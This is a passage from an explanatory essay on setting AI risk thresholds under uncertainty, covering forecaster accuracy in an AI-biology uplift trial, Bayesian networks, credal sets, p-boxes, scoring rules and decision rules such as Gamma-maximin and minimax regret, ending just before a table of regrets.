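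Their method links the steps by basing them on the same test scores. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts. This assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Correcting it takes a lot of information, because ten inputs form 45 pairs, and each pair may be correlated to a different degree.

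### Updating a network of probabilities

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to set thresholds for cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected conditions, with a table showing how probable each condition is under every combination of the conditions that lead directly to it. Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software. They break the threat into variables that evaluators can measure, then recombine them into a risk estimate. They don't propose one definitive threshold.

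An invented example shows how a test result can change a risk estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI system can write convincing personal messages. If it can, 10% of recipients fall for them, and if it can't, 2% do. The expected rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%, or 6%. Evaluators then give the system a test that a capable system passes 90% of the time and an incapable one passes 30% of the time. If the system passes, the probability that it is capable rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, and the expected rate rises to 8%.

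A perfect test would take the rate to 10%. But if experts disagree about whether convincing messages fool 5% or 50% of recipients, a test of how well the AI system writes won't settle that.

The tables also become large. For a condition that depends on ten others, each either true or false, someone must supply 1,024 probabilities (2^10). Standard networks also can't contain loops. Analysts therefore need extra methods to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other, as Jackson and colleagues explain in their workshop paper.

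### Pricing events that have never happened

Even a large network includes only the harms its builders thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for others. One group would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The two groups would repeat the process, each learning from the other's work.

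In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the US government should run the same kind of exercise for the most severe AI risks as it has run for terrorism insurance. In a 2024 federal exercise, insurers had to estimate the property damage, lost business and compensation for injured workers that would result if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta.

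The Atlanta question covers only how much the attack would cost if it happened, but a risk threshold also needs the probability of the attack. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to supply that probability too, but the Atlanta exercise doesn't show that they could do it well. Regulators also can't count on insurance prices as a check, because insurers are pulling back from AI, a trend Allen (2026) describes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

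The total also depends on how many stories the writers produce. Ten separate catastrophes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year and a cost of $200 billion, give an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If the writers think of ten more like these, the estimate doubles, although the world is no more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain pessimism as well, because underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability.

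### What more testing would settle

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from a lack of data. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little about their operations, especially their failures, and that victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations. Better evidence can help. The survey by Parry and colleagues accompanied a trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's abilities in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly gave some of them access to language models as well as the internet. Before the results came in, the forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

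| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With two groups of nearly equal size, those results amount to about five successes without language models and four with them. Chance can strongly affect such small counts, so four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 13%. That range still excludes the median forecast of 27% for the language models of summer 2025.

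Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters reconsidered the risk of an outbreak. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed noticeably. But the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial's results, so some of the new agreement may have come from people moving towards the group.

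Much of the disagreement is about how laboratory skill leads to an outbreak. Even the forecasters who best predicted the trial, which measured that skill, disagreed about the wider risk. Among the 15 whom Parry and colleagues identified as most accurate, the middle half of the original outbreak estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a later trial gave different results. The median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded and 1.3% if half of them did. A tenfold increase in the success rate raised the median about fourfold, while the forecasters' original estimates differed by a factor of 200. Testing can settle what an AI system enables a novice to do in a laboratory, but it provides much less evidence about how many people would try to start an epidemic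 or whether health authorities would contain it.

The problem in cybersecurity is similar. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors in their calculation contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Even a perfect measurement of the chance that an attack succeeds would leave the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage uncertain.

Test results also go out of date as attackers adapt. The Clop ransomware group used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. Defenders change their methods too, and AI systems improve. Repeating the tests would keep the estimates current, but participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field had the resources to do so. The workshop paper also warns that as more attackers use AI, it will become harder to tell how well they would have done without it. Estimates of AI's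 contribution could then become less certain even as data about attacks accumulate.

Evaluators choose tests with particular harms in mind, so testing is least likely to reveal harms that nobody has listed. The workshop participants suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is above a threshold, but not that it is below one.

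### Scoring and combining forecasters

Some researchers think a regulator can still use a single number despite wide disagreement. Forecasters make many predictions that can be checked, so a regulator can find out who is accurate, give those people more weight and combine their answers. Weather forecasters already combine several models in this way, with good results. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical risk score can give a false sense of precision, and a record of accuracy would also partly address that concern.

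The Active Site trial offers some support. Superforecasters came closest to the results and virologists were furthest away, although the groups were small and luck may have played a part. A longer record makes the choice of forecasters less obvious. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025.

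On AI and biology, forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Most participants in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In the Active Site trial, forecasters greatly overestimated how much language models would help novices. A regulator couldn't correct for both errors by shifting every forecast in the same direction.

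The o3 result also casts doubt on how well forecasters can judge what a future test result would imply. The median expert had said that AI matching the virologists would mean an annual epidemic risk of 1.5%. After AI had matched them, forecasters in the later survey still gave a median of 0.3%. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, but a regulator who had used the earlier forecast to set a capability threshold would have assumed a risk five times the later estimate.

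Scoring works badly for the rare events that matter most. If one forecaster always puts the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.005% and another always puts it at 1%, each year without an outbreak favours the first by a factor of only about 1.01 (0.99995 / 0.99). It would take about 300 such years to favour the first by twenty to one. Researchers therefore have to score forecasters on more common events and hope that their skill carries over to rare ones. It is also still unclear whether accuracy over a few years carries over to longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to examine this as more questions resolve by 2030 (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

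The method of combining forecasts can also decide whether an estimate exceeds a limit, as the choice of midpoint did in the release example. Suppose three forecasters give 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the quartiles and median from the outbreak survey. Their ordinary average is about 0.44%, which is above a limit of 0.2%, but their geometric mean is about 0.11%, which is below it. A law could specify one method in advance, which would prevent anyone from picking the most convenient result, but forecasters' past scores on common events don't show which method is most accurate for rare ones.

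Combined estimates may be more reliable for comparing safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out in a workshop paper that two risk models can give very different estimates of annual damage even when the same safeguard reduces it most in both. That result could help a developer decide which safeguard to build first, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining risk was below a fixed limit.

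## What a point, an interval and a set of probabilities can each express

A developer that has gathered estimates from forecasters and risk models still has to decide how to write them down. It could give a single number (a point), an interval, a credal set, a probability distribution over the possible probabilities, or a word such as "low". Each form leaves something out, and a regulator who sees only the final statement can't recover it. In the release example, the limit on p is 0.01 and the narrower evidence leaves open every value from 0.001 to 0.05. The developer's statement might then take any of these forms:

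| Form | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.0071 | a definite answer about the limit | how far reasonable estimates differ |
| Interval | 0.001 to 0.05 | the smallest and largest reasonable estimates | any weighting of the values in between, and any link with other events |
| Credal set | every distribution with p from 0.001 to 0.05 | a range for every event, and how the events vary together | any grounds for weighting the distributions |
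| Distribution over probabilities | equal weight on every value from 0.001 to 0.05 | the weights, and so a mean and percentiles | whether the weights rest on evidence or convenience |
| Word | "low" | a rough ranking, if everyone uses the words alike | the figures needed to check a limit |

A published scale would make the word more useful by tying it to an interval fixed in advance. Suppose "low" meant 0.001 to 0.01 and "moderate" meant 0.01 to 0.1. But the developer's range covers all of "low" and part of "moderate", so if the rules allowed only one word, the developer would still have to choose between passing and failing.

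### Reading an interval against a limit

The interval from 0.001 to 0.05 meets the limit of 0.01 if judged by its lower end or geometric midpoint (0.0071), but not if judged by its arithmetic midpoint (0.0255) or upper end. On the wider evidence, which extends the interval to 0.10, the geometric midpoint is exactly 0.01, so the model would just pass by that measure. A clause saying only that "the estimated probability must not exceed 0.01" doesn't specify which of these values to use. Nuclear regulators face a similar choice between means and high percentiles.

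The two ends of an interval can be interpreted as buying and selling prices. If a ticket pays $1,000 when the model turns out to be dangerous, someone whose probabilities run from 0.001 to 0.05 would buy it for up to $1 and sell it for $50 or more, but would not trade at prices in between. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, compares this gap to the one between buying and selling prices on a stock market, which widens around a company's earnings announcement because dealers want protection against traders with private information. A regulator is in a similar position to the dealer, since the developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does.

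An interval can also include values that nobody has any reason to believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe a coin found across the street from a factory that makes two kinds of trick coin. One kind lands heads a quarter of the time and the other three-quarters of the time. The interval from 1/4 to 3/4 includes 1/2, although the factory makes no fair coins. A set containing only 1/4 and 3/4 would leave out 1/2.

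The AI equivalent might be two tests that conflict because one is faulty, so that p is either 0.001 or 0.05 and nothing in between. Excluding the values in between doesn't affect whether p could exceed the limit, but it can affect a choice among options. In Troffaes' example of the six bets on a coin, one bet is the best for middling probabilities but not at either end, so it would never be the best if only the two ends were possible.

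### Putting weights on the probabilities

A distribution over probabilities, or second-order distribution, assigns weights to the probabilities, which an interval does not do. The weights are useful when they have a basis, such as forecasters' track records. Without one, people often spread the weight evenly, but there is more than one way to do that.

One analyst might give equal weight to equal stretches of the interval, so that 0.01 to 0.02 gets as much as 0.04 to 0.05. Another might give equal weight to equal factors, so that 0.001 to 0.002 gets as much as 0.02 to 0.04. Neither has added any evidence, but their results differ:

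| Weight spread evenly over | Mean of p | Median of p | Weight on values up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal stretches | 0.0255 | 0.0255 | 18% |
| equal factors | 0.0125 | 0.0071 | 59% |

The first analyst would fail the model. The second would pass it by the median and fail it by the mean.

Equal weights can also depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) gives the example of an investor who considers three economic scenarios equally likely. The best stock has an average payoff of 41, and another averages about 40.3. The investor then splits one scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, and weights all four scenarios equally. The averages become 36.25 and 42.5, so the investor switches stocks, although life on Mars affects none of the payoffs.

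### Three steps that must all happen

The differences between the forms grow when a risk depends on several events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and analysts have estimated the probability of each by itself (its marginal probability). The ranges are 0.1 to 0.5 for the first, 0.05 to 0.3 for the second and 0.01 to 0.2 for the third.

If the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't change the chances of the others, the probability that all three happen is the product of the three marginal probabilities. It runs from 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03.

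If nobody knows how the steps are related, multiplying their probabilities isn't justified. All three steps can't happen together more often than the rarest of them happens, so the probability is at most 0.2. It reaches 0.2 if every attacker who manages the third step also manages the other two. It could also be zero, because there might be no attacker who manages all three. For any three events, the lowest possible value is the sum of their probabilities minus two, or zero if that is negative. These limits are called Fréchet bounds.

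An analyst often has partial knowledge of how the steps are related. For example, the steps may draw on the same skills, so that completing all three is at least as likely as it would be if they were independent. Or the analyst may know from experience that attackers who complete the first two steps complete the third at most 40% of the time. The probability of completing the first two is at most 0.3, so the probability of completing all three is at most 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

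| What the analyst knows about the steps | Probability that all three happen |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.00005 to 0.03 |
| All three together are at least as likely as under independence | 0.00005 to 0.2 |
| The third follows the first two at most 40% of the time | 0 to 0.12 |
| Nothing | 0 to 0.2 |

The three separate intervals are the same in every row, so they can't express what distinguishes one row from another. A credal set can, because it consists of distributions over all eight combinations of success and failure, and the analyst can remove any distribution that conflicts with what is known about how the steps are related.

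Assuming independence can affect whether a risk is judged to meet a limit. If the limit were 0.05, an analyst who assumed independence could report that the risk was certainly acceptable, but one who made no assumption about dependence could not, because the upper figure would be almost seven times as high. Most AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, so they can understate the upper end of a range even when every input is right.

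Analysts can avoid some of this by asking each expert to estimate the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Analysts can then multiply those chances whether or not the steps are independent, although the experts have to be able to judge how each step depends on the earlier ones.

A full credal set is too unwieldy for a regulator to compare directly with a limit. A developer could calculate with the set and then report only the lower and upper probabilities of the event that the limit covers. This loses much less information than reducing every step of the calculation to an interval.

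### Probability boxes

Harms also differ in size, and a limit may be a curve that allows a smaller probability for a larger loss. To compare an imprecise estimate with such a curve, an analyst can use a probability box, or p-box, which gives a lower and an upper probability for every size of loss. On a graph, it looks like two curves with a space between them. An invented p-box for annual losses might include these values:

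| Annual loss of at least | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| $10 billion | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| $100 billion | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

If the whole upper curve lies below the limit, the estimate meets the limit however anyone resolves the imprecision. If the lower curve rises above the limit anywhere, the estimate fails. Otherwise, the evidence is not enough to determine whether the estimate meets the limit.

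The p-box also gives a range for expected loss. For simplicity, suppose that the only possible losses are zero and the three in the table. The upper curve gives a 0.02 chance of losing $100 billion, a 0.03 chance of losing $10 billion and a 0.05 chance of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion + $0.3 billion + $0.05 billion, or $2.35 billion. The same calculation on the lower curve gives $37 million. Most of the upper figure comes from the largest loss, for which there is usually the least evidence.

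A p-box compactly describes a credal set containing every distribution whose curve stays between the box's two bounding curves. That set may be larger than the evidence warrants. The box above allows a 0.05 chance of losing at least $10 billion together with a 0.0001 chance of losing at least $100 billion, so only one in 500 losses of at least $10 billion would reach $100 billion. An analyst might have good reason to rule out that combination, but can't do so by moving either curve. Separate p-boxes for two kinds of loss also omit any dependence between the losses, just as the three intervals did.

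### The case for a single number

A developer has to act however it states its uncertainty, and any action implies a trade-off between benefits and risks. Safeguarded release has a higher expected value than open release if p is above about 0.0044, where 10 − 1010p equals 6 − 106p, and a higher expected value than holding back if p is below about 0.057. A developer that chooses safeguarded release to maximise expected value therefore acts as if p were between those figures, whether or not it writes down a number. On this argument, it may as well state one, so that others can check whether it uses the same number next time. The philosopher Adam Elga adds that a person guided only by a range may turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit.

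The argument is sound as a case for consistency, but the choice shows only that p lies within a wide range. Safeguarded release is the best option for every value of p in a range whose upper end is nearly thirteen times its lower end.

If a developer has grounds for a second-order distribution, it can reduce the distribution to a single number for many purposes. The expected value of open release is 10 − 1010p for any given p, so its average over the distribution depends only on the mean of p. With a mean of 0.0125, safeguarded release is worth about $4.7 billion and open release has an expected loss. Safeguarded release is also the best option at the geometric midpoint of 0.0071 and the arithmetic midpoint of 0.0255. People who disagree about whether the model meets the limit could therefore agree about what to do with it.

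The mean is not enough when several outcomes depend on the same unknown. Suppose a developer trains two models by the same method, and p is the unknown share of models trained that way that are dangerous. The probability that both are dangerous is the mean of p², not the square of the mean of p. If the weight is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, this probability is about 0.00032, while squaring the mean gives half that.

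Another advantage of a point is that a regulator can score it against what happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of rain expects a score of 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.33 for reporting 90%. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and only by doing so.

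Even this depends on the forecaster's attitude to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a score that rewards honesty from people who care only about their average payment may not do so for people who dislike risk. Under the Brier score, for example, a cautious forecaster can report 50% and be sure of the same penalty whatever happens. The organiser can correct for this by adjusting the payments, but only if they know how much the forecaster dislikes risk. Scores also take a very long time to distinguish good forecasters of rare catastrophes from bad ones, so for those events the advantage of a point is largely theoretical.

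### Scoring an interval

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that intervals have no strictly proper score of the usual kind, which penalizes each forecast with a single number that changes continuously as the forecast does.

They illustrate the problem with an adapted Brier score. If the event happens, the penalty is the square of the gap between 1 and the upper end of the interval. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is the square of the lower end. Anyone could avoid both penalties by reporting the interval from 0 to 1, so the score needs an extra penalty for width.

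Suppose the penalty for width equals the width. The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 then receives a total penalty of 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whatever happens, while the point 0.5 receives only 0.25. A forecaster whose honest answer is the interval would do better to report the point. Reducing the penalty for width doesn't solve the problem. If it is less than three-eighths of the width, the interval's total penalty is below 0.25, and a forecaster who firmly believes 0.5 would do better to report the interval. At exactly three-eighths, the two reports receive the same total penalty, so neither forecaster does better by being honest.

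A better scoring formula wouldn't help either, because any interval has one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't. As a point forecast moves from 0 to 1, its penalty if the event happens changes continuously from the worst possible to the best possible, so some point has the same penalty as the interval in that case. Nobody has a reason to report whichever of the two has the higher penalty if the event doesn't happen. If those penalties are also equal, the score can't distinguish the interval from the point.

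There are several ways around this result, each with a drawback. Seidenfeld and colleagues keep two separate penalties, one for the lower end of the interval and one for the upper end, and use the second only to break ties in the first. An honest report is then the single best choice for a forecaster who judges each report by its worst expected penalty. But the organiser can't add the two penalties together. If it did, a forecaster who knew nothing and honestly reported 0 to 1 would get a penalty of 2, but could reduce it to 1.5 by reporting 0.5.

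*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) has the person who will use the forecast announce the possible ways of combining the reported probabilities into one, and how likely each is to be used. After receiving the report, that person picks one of these ways at random, takes the action that looks best under the combined probability, and pays the forecaster a share of the result. The forecaster can't tell which part of the report will matter, so misstating any part could lead to a worse decision and a smaller payment. This works only if the available actions are varied enough for a small change in probability to change the decision. It would work poorly in the release example, where the developer would choose safeguarded release for any p between 0.0044 and 0.057, so a forecaster could misstate p within that range without affecting the decision.

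An ordinary score can reveal a set of probabilities if the forecaster may name more than one acceptable report. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that the reports that are best under at least one of her probabilities are exactly those probabilities. But a forecaster who judges each report by its worst expected penalty will give a single point. Under the Brier score, that point is 0.5 if her range includes it, and otherwise the end of her range nearest to 0.5. For the interval in the release example, she would report 0.05. A regulator who asks for single numbers may therefore unknowingly receive the upper ends of cautious forecasters' ranges.

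Forecasters already receive scores for some intervals. The Delphi group, which ran the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with US government funding, asked teams for ranges of case numbers, hospital admissions and deaths. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) explains that the group penalised each range for its width and, much more heavily, for the distance by which the true number fell outside it. At the 95% level, for example, each death outside the range adds 40 to the penalty, so a range of 1,000 to 1,400 deaths would receive a penalty of 400 if the true number fell inside it and 2,400 if the true number was 1,450.

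This method can't score an interval for p. A death toll can fall inside a range, but whether a model is dangerous is recorded as 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.001 and 0.05. The Delphi group's score also encouraged teams to report the central range of a distribution, which someone with a single precise distribution can do.

Konek proposes penalising both accepting bets that turn out to lose and failing to accept bets that turn out to win. If accepting losing bets carries the heavier penalty, being imprecise can be reasonable. Somebody has to decide how much heavier that penalty should be, and a regulator and a developer would probably disagree.

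### Whether a sharp number claims too much

The main philosophical argument against a single number is that a belief should be as specific as the evidence for it and no more so. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, discusses the philosopher Jim Joyce's version of this argument using a "mystery coin". Its chance of heads is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95, and nothing else is known about it. Many people would say that the probability of heads is 0.5. Joyce objects that this answer treats a biased coin as ruled out, although the evidence doesn't rule it out. In his view, the right response is to keep every value from 0.05 to 0.95, and the width of the range roughly measures how specific the evidence is.

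The objection also applies to a second-order distribution chosen only because nothing better was available. The analyst who gave equal weight to equal stretches of the release interval is committed to an 82% probability that p is above the limit, and the one who gave equal weight to equal factors is committed to 41%, but the evidence supports neither figure.

Schoenfield replies that Joyce's conclusion conflicts with the view that rational beliefs are simply those that best serve the aim of accuracy, even though Joyce shares that aim. Her argument has the same structure as the impossibility result for scores. For any imprecise opinion about heads, and any reasonable numerical measure of accuracy, some single probability is at least as accurate however the coin lands. Even if the measure isn't numerical, 0.5 is never less accurate than a range centred on 0.5, provided the measure treats heads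 and tails alike. The pursuit of accuracy therefore can't require anyone to be imprecise. But Schoenfield finds it implausible that the evidence before an election could require a figure like 0.63451 for one candidate's victory, and suggests that it may sometimes be indeterminate what a person should believe.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept a similar result, that any plausible numerical measure of accuracy must treat an imprecise opinion as if it were one point within its range. But they think this result overlooks the purpose of imprecision. Someone who has flipped a coin dozens of times and judged it fair is exactly as accurate about the next toss as someone who assigns a probability of 0.5 to heads on a coin they have never seen, but the first person has much better evidence. A measure of accuracy on one event can't capture that difference, yet a regulator has good reason to care about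 it, because it affects how likely the estimate is to change after another test.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, raises a different objection, that imprecise probabilities are as arbitrary as precise ones. If the evidence doesn't justify choosing exactly 0.02, it presumably doesn't justify choosing 0.001 over 0.0009 as the lower end of a range. Carr's alternative is to be uncertain about what one ought to believe, which is a kind of precise view. This gives the weights in a second-order distribution a clear meaning even when there is no true chance to discover, as with a newly trained model, but it gives an analyst no method for choosing them.

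Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that it is always irrational to replace a precise opinion with an imprecise one arbitrarily, but that it can be rational to replace an imprecise opinion with a precise one arbitrarily. On this view, a developer with a range of probabilities could settle on one number in order to act, but it couldn't widen a firm estimate of 0.02 into a range that happened to include the limit. Letting developers choose a number this way would be dangerous in a threshold, because a developer could settle on 0.0071 and pass. The rules would have to specify, before anyone knew the range, how to choose the number.

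Carr's objection is less troubling for the lower end of the interval than for the upper one. Changing the lower end from 0.001 to 0.0009 would hardly affect any decision in the release example. But raising the upper end from 0.05 to 0.06 would turn the lower expectation of safeguarded release from a gain of $0.7 billion into a loss of about $0.4 billion. A developer that judged each option by its lower expectation would therefore hold the model back.

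## Gamma-maximin: judging each option by its worst expected value

A developer that can't settle on one probability can still compare the lowest expected values that its evidence leaves open. Gamma-maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose lower expectation is highest. The Greek letter gamma stands for the set of distributions, and "maximin" means making a minimum as large as possible. If C is the credal set and E_P(d) is the expected value of option d under distribution P, the developer chooses the option d with the largest value of

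lower expectation of d = minimum of E_P(d) over all P in C

In the release example, in billions of dollars, this gives:

| Option | Lower expectation, p from 0.001 to 0.05 | Lower expectation, p from 0.001 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | −40.5 | −91.0 |
| Limited release | −17.7 | −43.1 |
| Safeguarded release | 0.7 | −4.6 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

A developer following the rule would release the model with safeguards on the narrower evidence and withhold it on the wider. The choice here depends only on the upper end of the interval, and it changes when that end passes about 0.057.

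Troffaes compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution that is worst for the player. The comparison partly fits deliberate misuse, since attackers look for the weakest safeguard. It fits less well when the unknown is a fact about the model, because nobody chose that fact to harm the developer.

### Computing the lowest expected value

The developer only has to check the set's extreme points, which are the distributions that aren't mixtures of others in the set. The expected value of a mixture of two distributions lies between their expected values, so the minimum always occurs at an extreme point. With only two states, the extreme points are the two ends of the interval.

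In Troffaes' coin example, the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails. Its expected value is 2.28 if the probability of heads is 0.28 and 2.70 if it is 0.70, so its lower expectation is 2.28. Another bet pays 2.35 however the coin lands. The other four bets have lower expectations between 0.93 and 1.25, so Gamma-maximin selects the bet that always pays 2.35.

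Larger problems need a linear programme, a standard method of finding the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum when the constraints are also weighted sums. In the three-step attack from the previous section, suppose that a model is dangerous exactly when all three steps would succeed. The unknowns are the probabilities of the eight combinations of success and failure. They must add up to one, and the success probability they give for each step must fall within that step's range.

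The highest probability of danger is then 0.2, which gives safeguarded release a lower expectation of −15.2. If the analyst also knows that the third step follows the first two at most 40% of the time, these figures become 0.12 and −6.7. The developer should hold back in both cases. An analyst who assumed the steps were independent would get a highest probability of 0.03 and a lower expectation of 2.8, and would recommend release.

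### What someone who follows the rule must accept

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for the preferences that correspond to this rule. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if that person chooses as if maximising the lowest expected value over some set of distributions.

Several of the axioms also belong to ordinary expected value theory. The person can rank any two options, and the rankings don't go in circles. An option that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good overall. Continuity is more contentious when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe. It implies that if a person prefers a good outcome to the status quo and the status quo to a disaster, some small enough chance of the disaster is worth taking for the good outcome. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify any chance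 of human extinction would reject this axiom, and therefore expected value theory.

The distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion, which requires that a person who is indifferent between two options find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Ellsberg's urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A $100 bet on black and a $100 bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of zero. A bettor can mix them by tossing a fair coin to decide which one to hold. The chance of winning is then half of 2/3, or 1/3, however many of the balls are black, so the mixture's expected value is exactly $33.33. Economists call this hedging because the two unknowns cancel.

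Under the usual independence axiom, someone who prefers one option to another must keep that preference after mixing both with any third option, which rules out a preference for hedging. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same payoff in every state, a weaker condition they call certainty-independence.

The urn shows why the difference matters. A bettor who follows Gamma-maximin prefers a bet on red, worth $33.33 at worst, to a bet on black, worth nothing at worst. Mixing each bet equally with a bet on yellow reverses the preference, because the mixture of red and yellow is worth only $16.67 at worst, while the mixture of black and yellow is worth $33.33. This is the pattern Ellsberg observed, with the stakes halved. The usual axiom rules out the reversal, but certainty-independence allows it because the bet on yellow doesn't pay the same in every state.

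These axioms make the rule a coherent way to choose, but they don't show that a regulator ought to adopt it. Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that people are not always averse to uncertainty. For example, many people would rather bet on a colour from an urn that can contain ten colours in unknown proportions than on one from an urn with known, equal proportions. If their choices are reasonable, uncertainty aversion can't be a requirement of rationality.

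### How a limit on the upper probability compares

A clause could require the upper probability of danger to be at most 0.01. This rule also judges the model by the least favourable distribution, and it can give the same answer as Gamma-maximin when the choice is between one kind of release and holding back.

Suppose a release gains g if the model is safe and loses h if it is dangerous, while holding back gains and loses nothing. If the upper probability is u, the lower expectation of release is g − (g + h)u. This is positive when u is below g / (g + h). The break-even figures are:

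| Option | Highest upper probability at which release is no worse than holding back |
|---|---|
| Open release | 10 / 1,010 = 0.0099 |
| Limited release | 7.7 / 507.7 = 0.015 |
| Safeguarded release | 6 / 106 = 0.057 |

A limit of 0.01 therefore matches Gamma-maximin closely for open release but not for safeguarded release. On the narrower evidence, the limit blocks a safeguarded release that has positive expected value under every distribution in the set.

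The limit can also be too lax, because it ignores benefits. If society would gain only $1 billion from a model that is safe and lose $1 trillion if it is dangerous, an upper probability of 0.008 would satisfy the limit, but the lower expectation would be a loss of about $7 billion. The limit also doesn't rank the options that pass. At the same upper probability, it would allow all three kinds of release in the original example. Gamma-maximin would select safeguarded release, which has a lower expectation of $5.2 billion, over open release, which has one of $1.9 billion.

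A larger difference appears if holding back has a cost. Suppose holding back would certainly lose the developer $5 billion, perhaps because a less careful rival would take the market. On the wider evidence, safeguarded release has a lower expectation of −4.6. This is better than −5, so a developer following Gamma-maximin would release the model even though p could be ten times the limit. The rule applies caution to every option, including inaction. A regulator who wants a limit that developers can't avoid by argument might see this as a weakness, because estimates of what a rival would do are at least as easy to skew as estimates of p.

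When several harms have separate limits, adding their worst-case figures can overstate the total risk. In the urn, black and yellow each have an upper probability of 2/3, but no distribution gives both colours 2/3. Someone who loses $100 if either colour is drawn therefore has a worst expected loss of $66.67, not the $133.33 obtained by adding the two upper figures. Gamma-maximin avoids this mistake by using one distribution at a time for all of an option's outcomes.

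### Giving the best case some weight

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed counting the best case as well as the worst. Each option gets the score

α × lower expectation + (1 − α) × upper expectation

where α is a number from 0 to 1. Setting α to 1 gives Gamma-maximin, and setting it to 0 means judging each option by its best case alone. Hill points out that the rule doesn't require uncertainty aversion, so it can accommodate people who prefer the urn with ten unknown colours.

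On the narrower evidence, open release ranks first only if α, the weight on the worst case, is below about 0.07, which means giving the best case more than thirteen times the weight of the worst. Above that, safeguarded release ranks first. On the wider evidence, open release ranks first below about 0.035, safeguarded release from there to about 0.56, and holding back above that.

In this example, using the Hurwicz rule is the same as choosing one value of p. Every kind of release is best at the lower end of the interval and worst at the upper end, so an option's score equals its expected value at a point between them. With α at 0.5, that point is the arithmetic midpoint, 0.0255 on the narrower evidence. A regulator could therefore use the rule to fix the value of p in advance, but the evidence doesn't determine what α should be. The equivalence doesn't hold in other problems, because the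 distribution that is worst for one option may be the best for another.

### Minimax regret

On the wider evidence, holding back avoids an expected loss of $4.6 billion if p is 0.10, but gives up an expected gain of $5.9 billion from safeguarded release if p is 0.001. Minimax regret, a rule suggested by Savage, takes account of that forgone gain, which gamma-maximin leaves out. An option's regret at a given p is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option at that p. The developer finds each option's largest regret over the credal set and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

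In the release example, the largest regret always occurs at one end of the interval. In billions of dollars, the regrets are:

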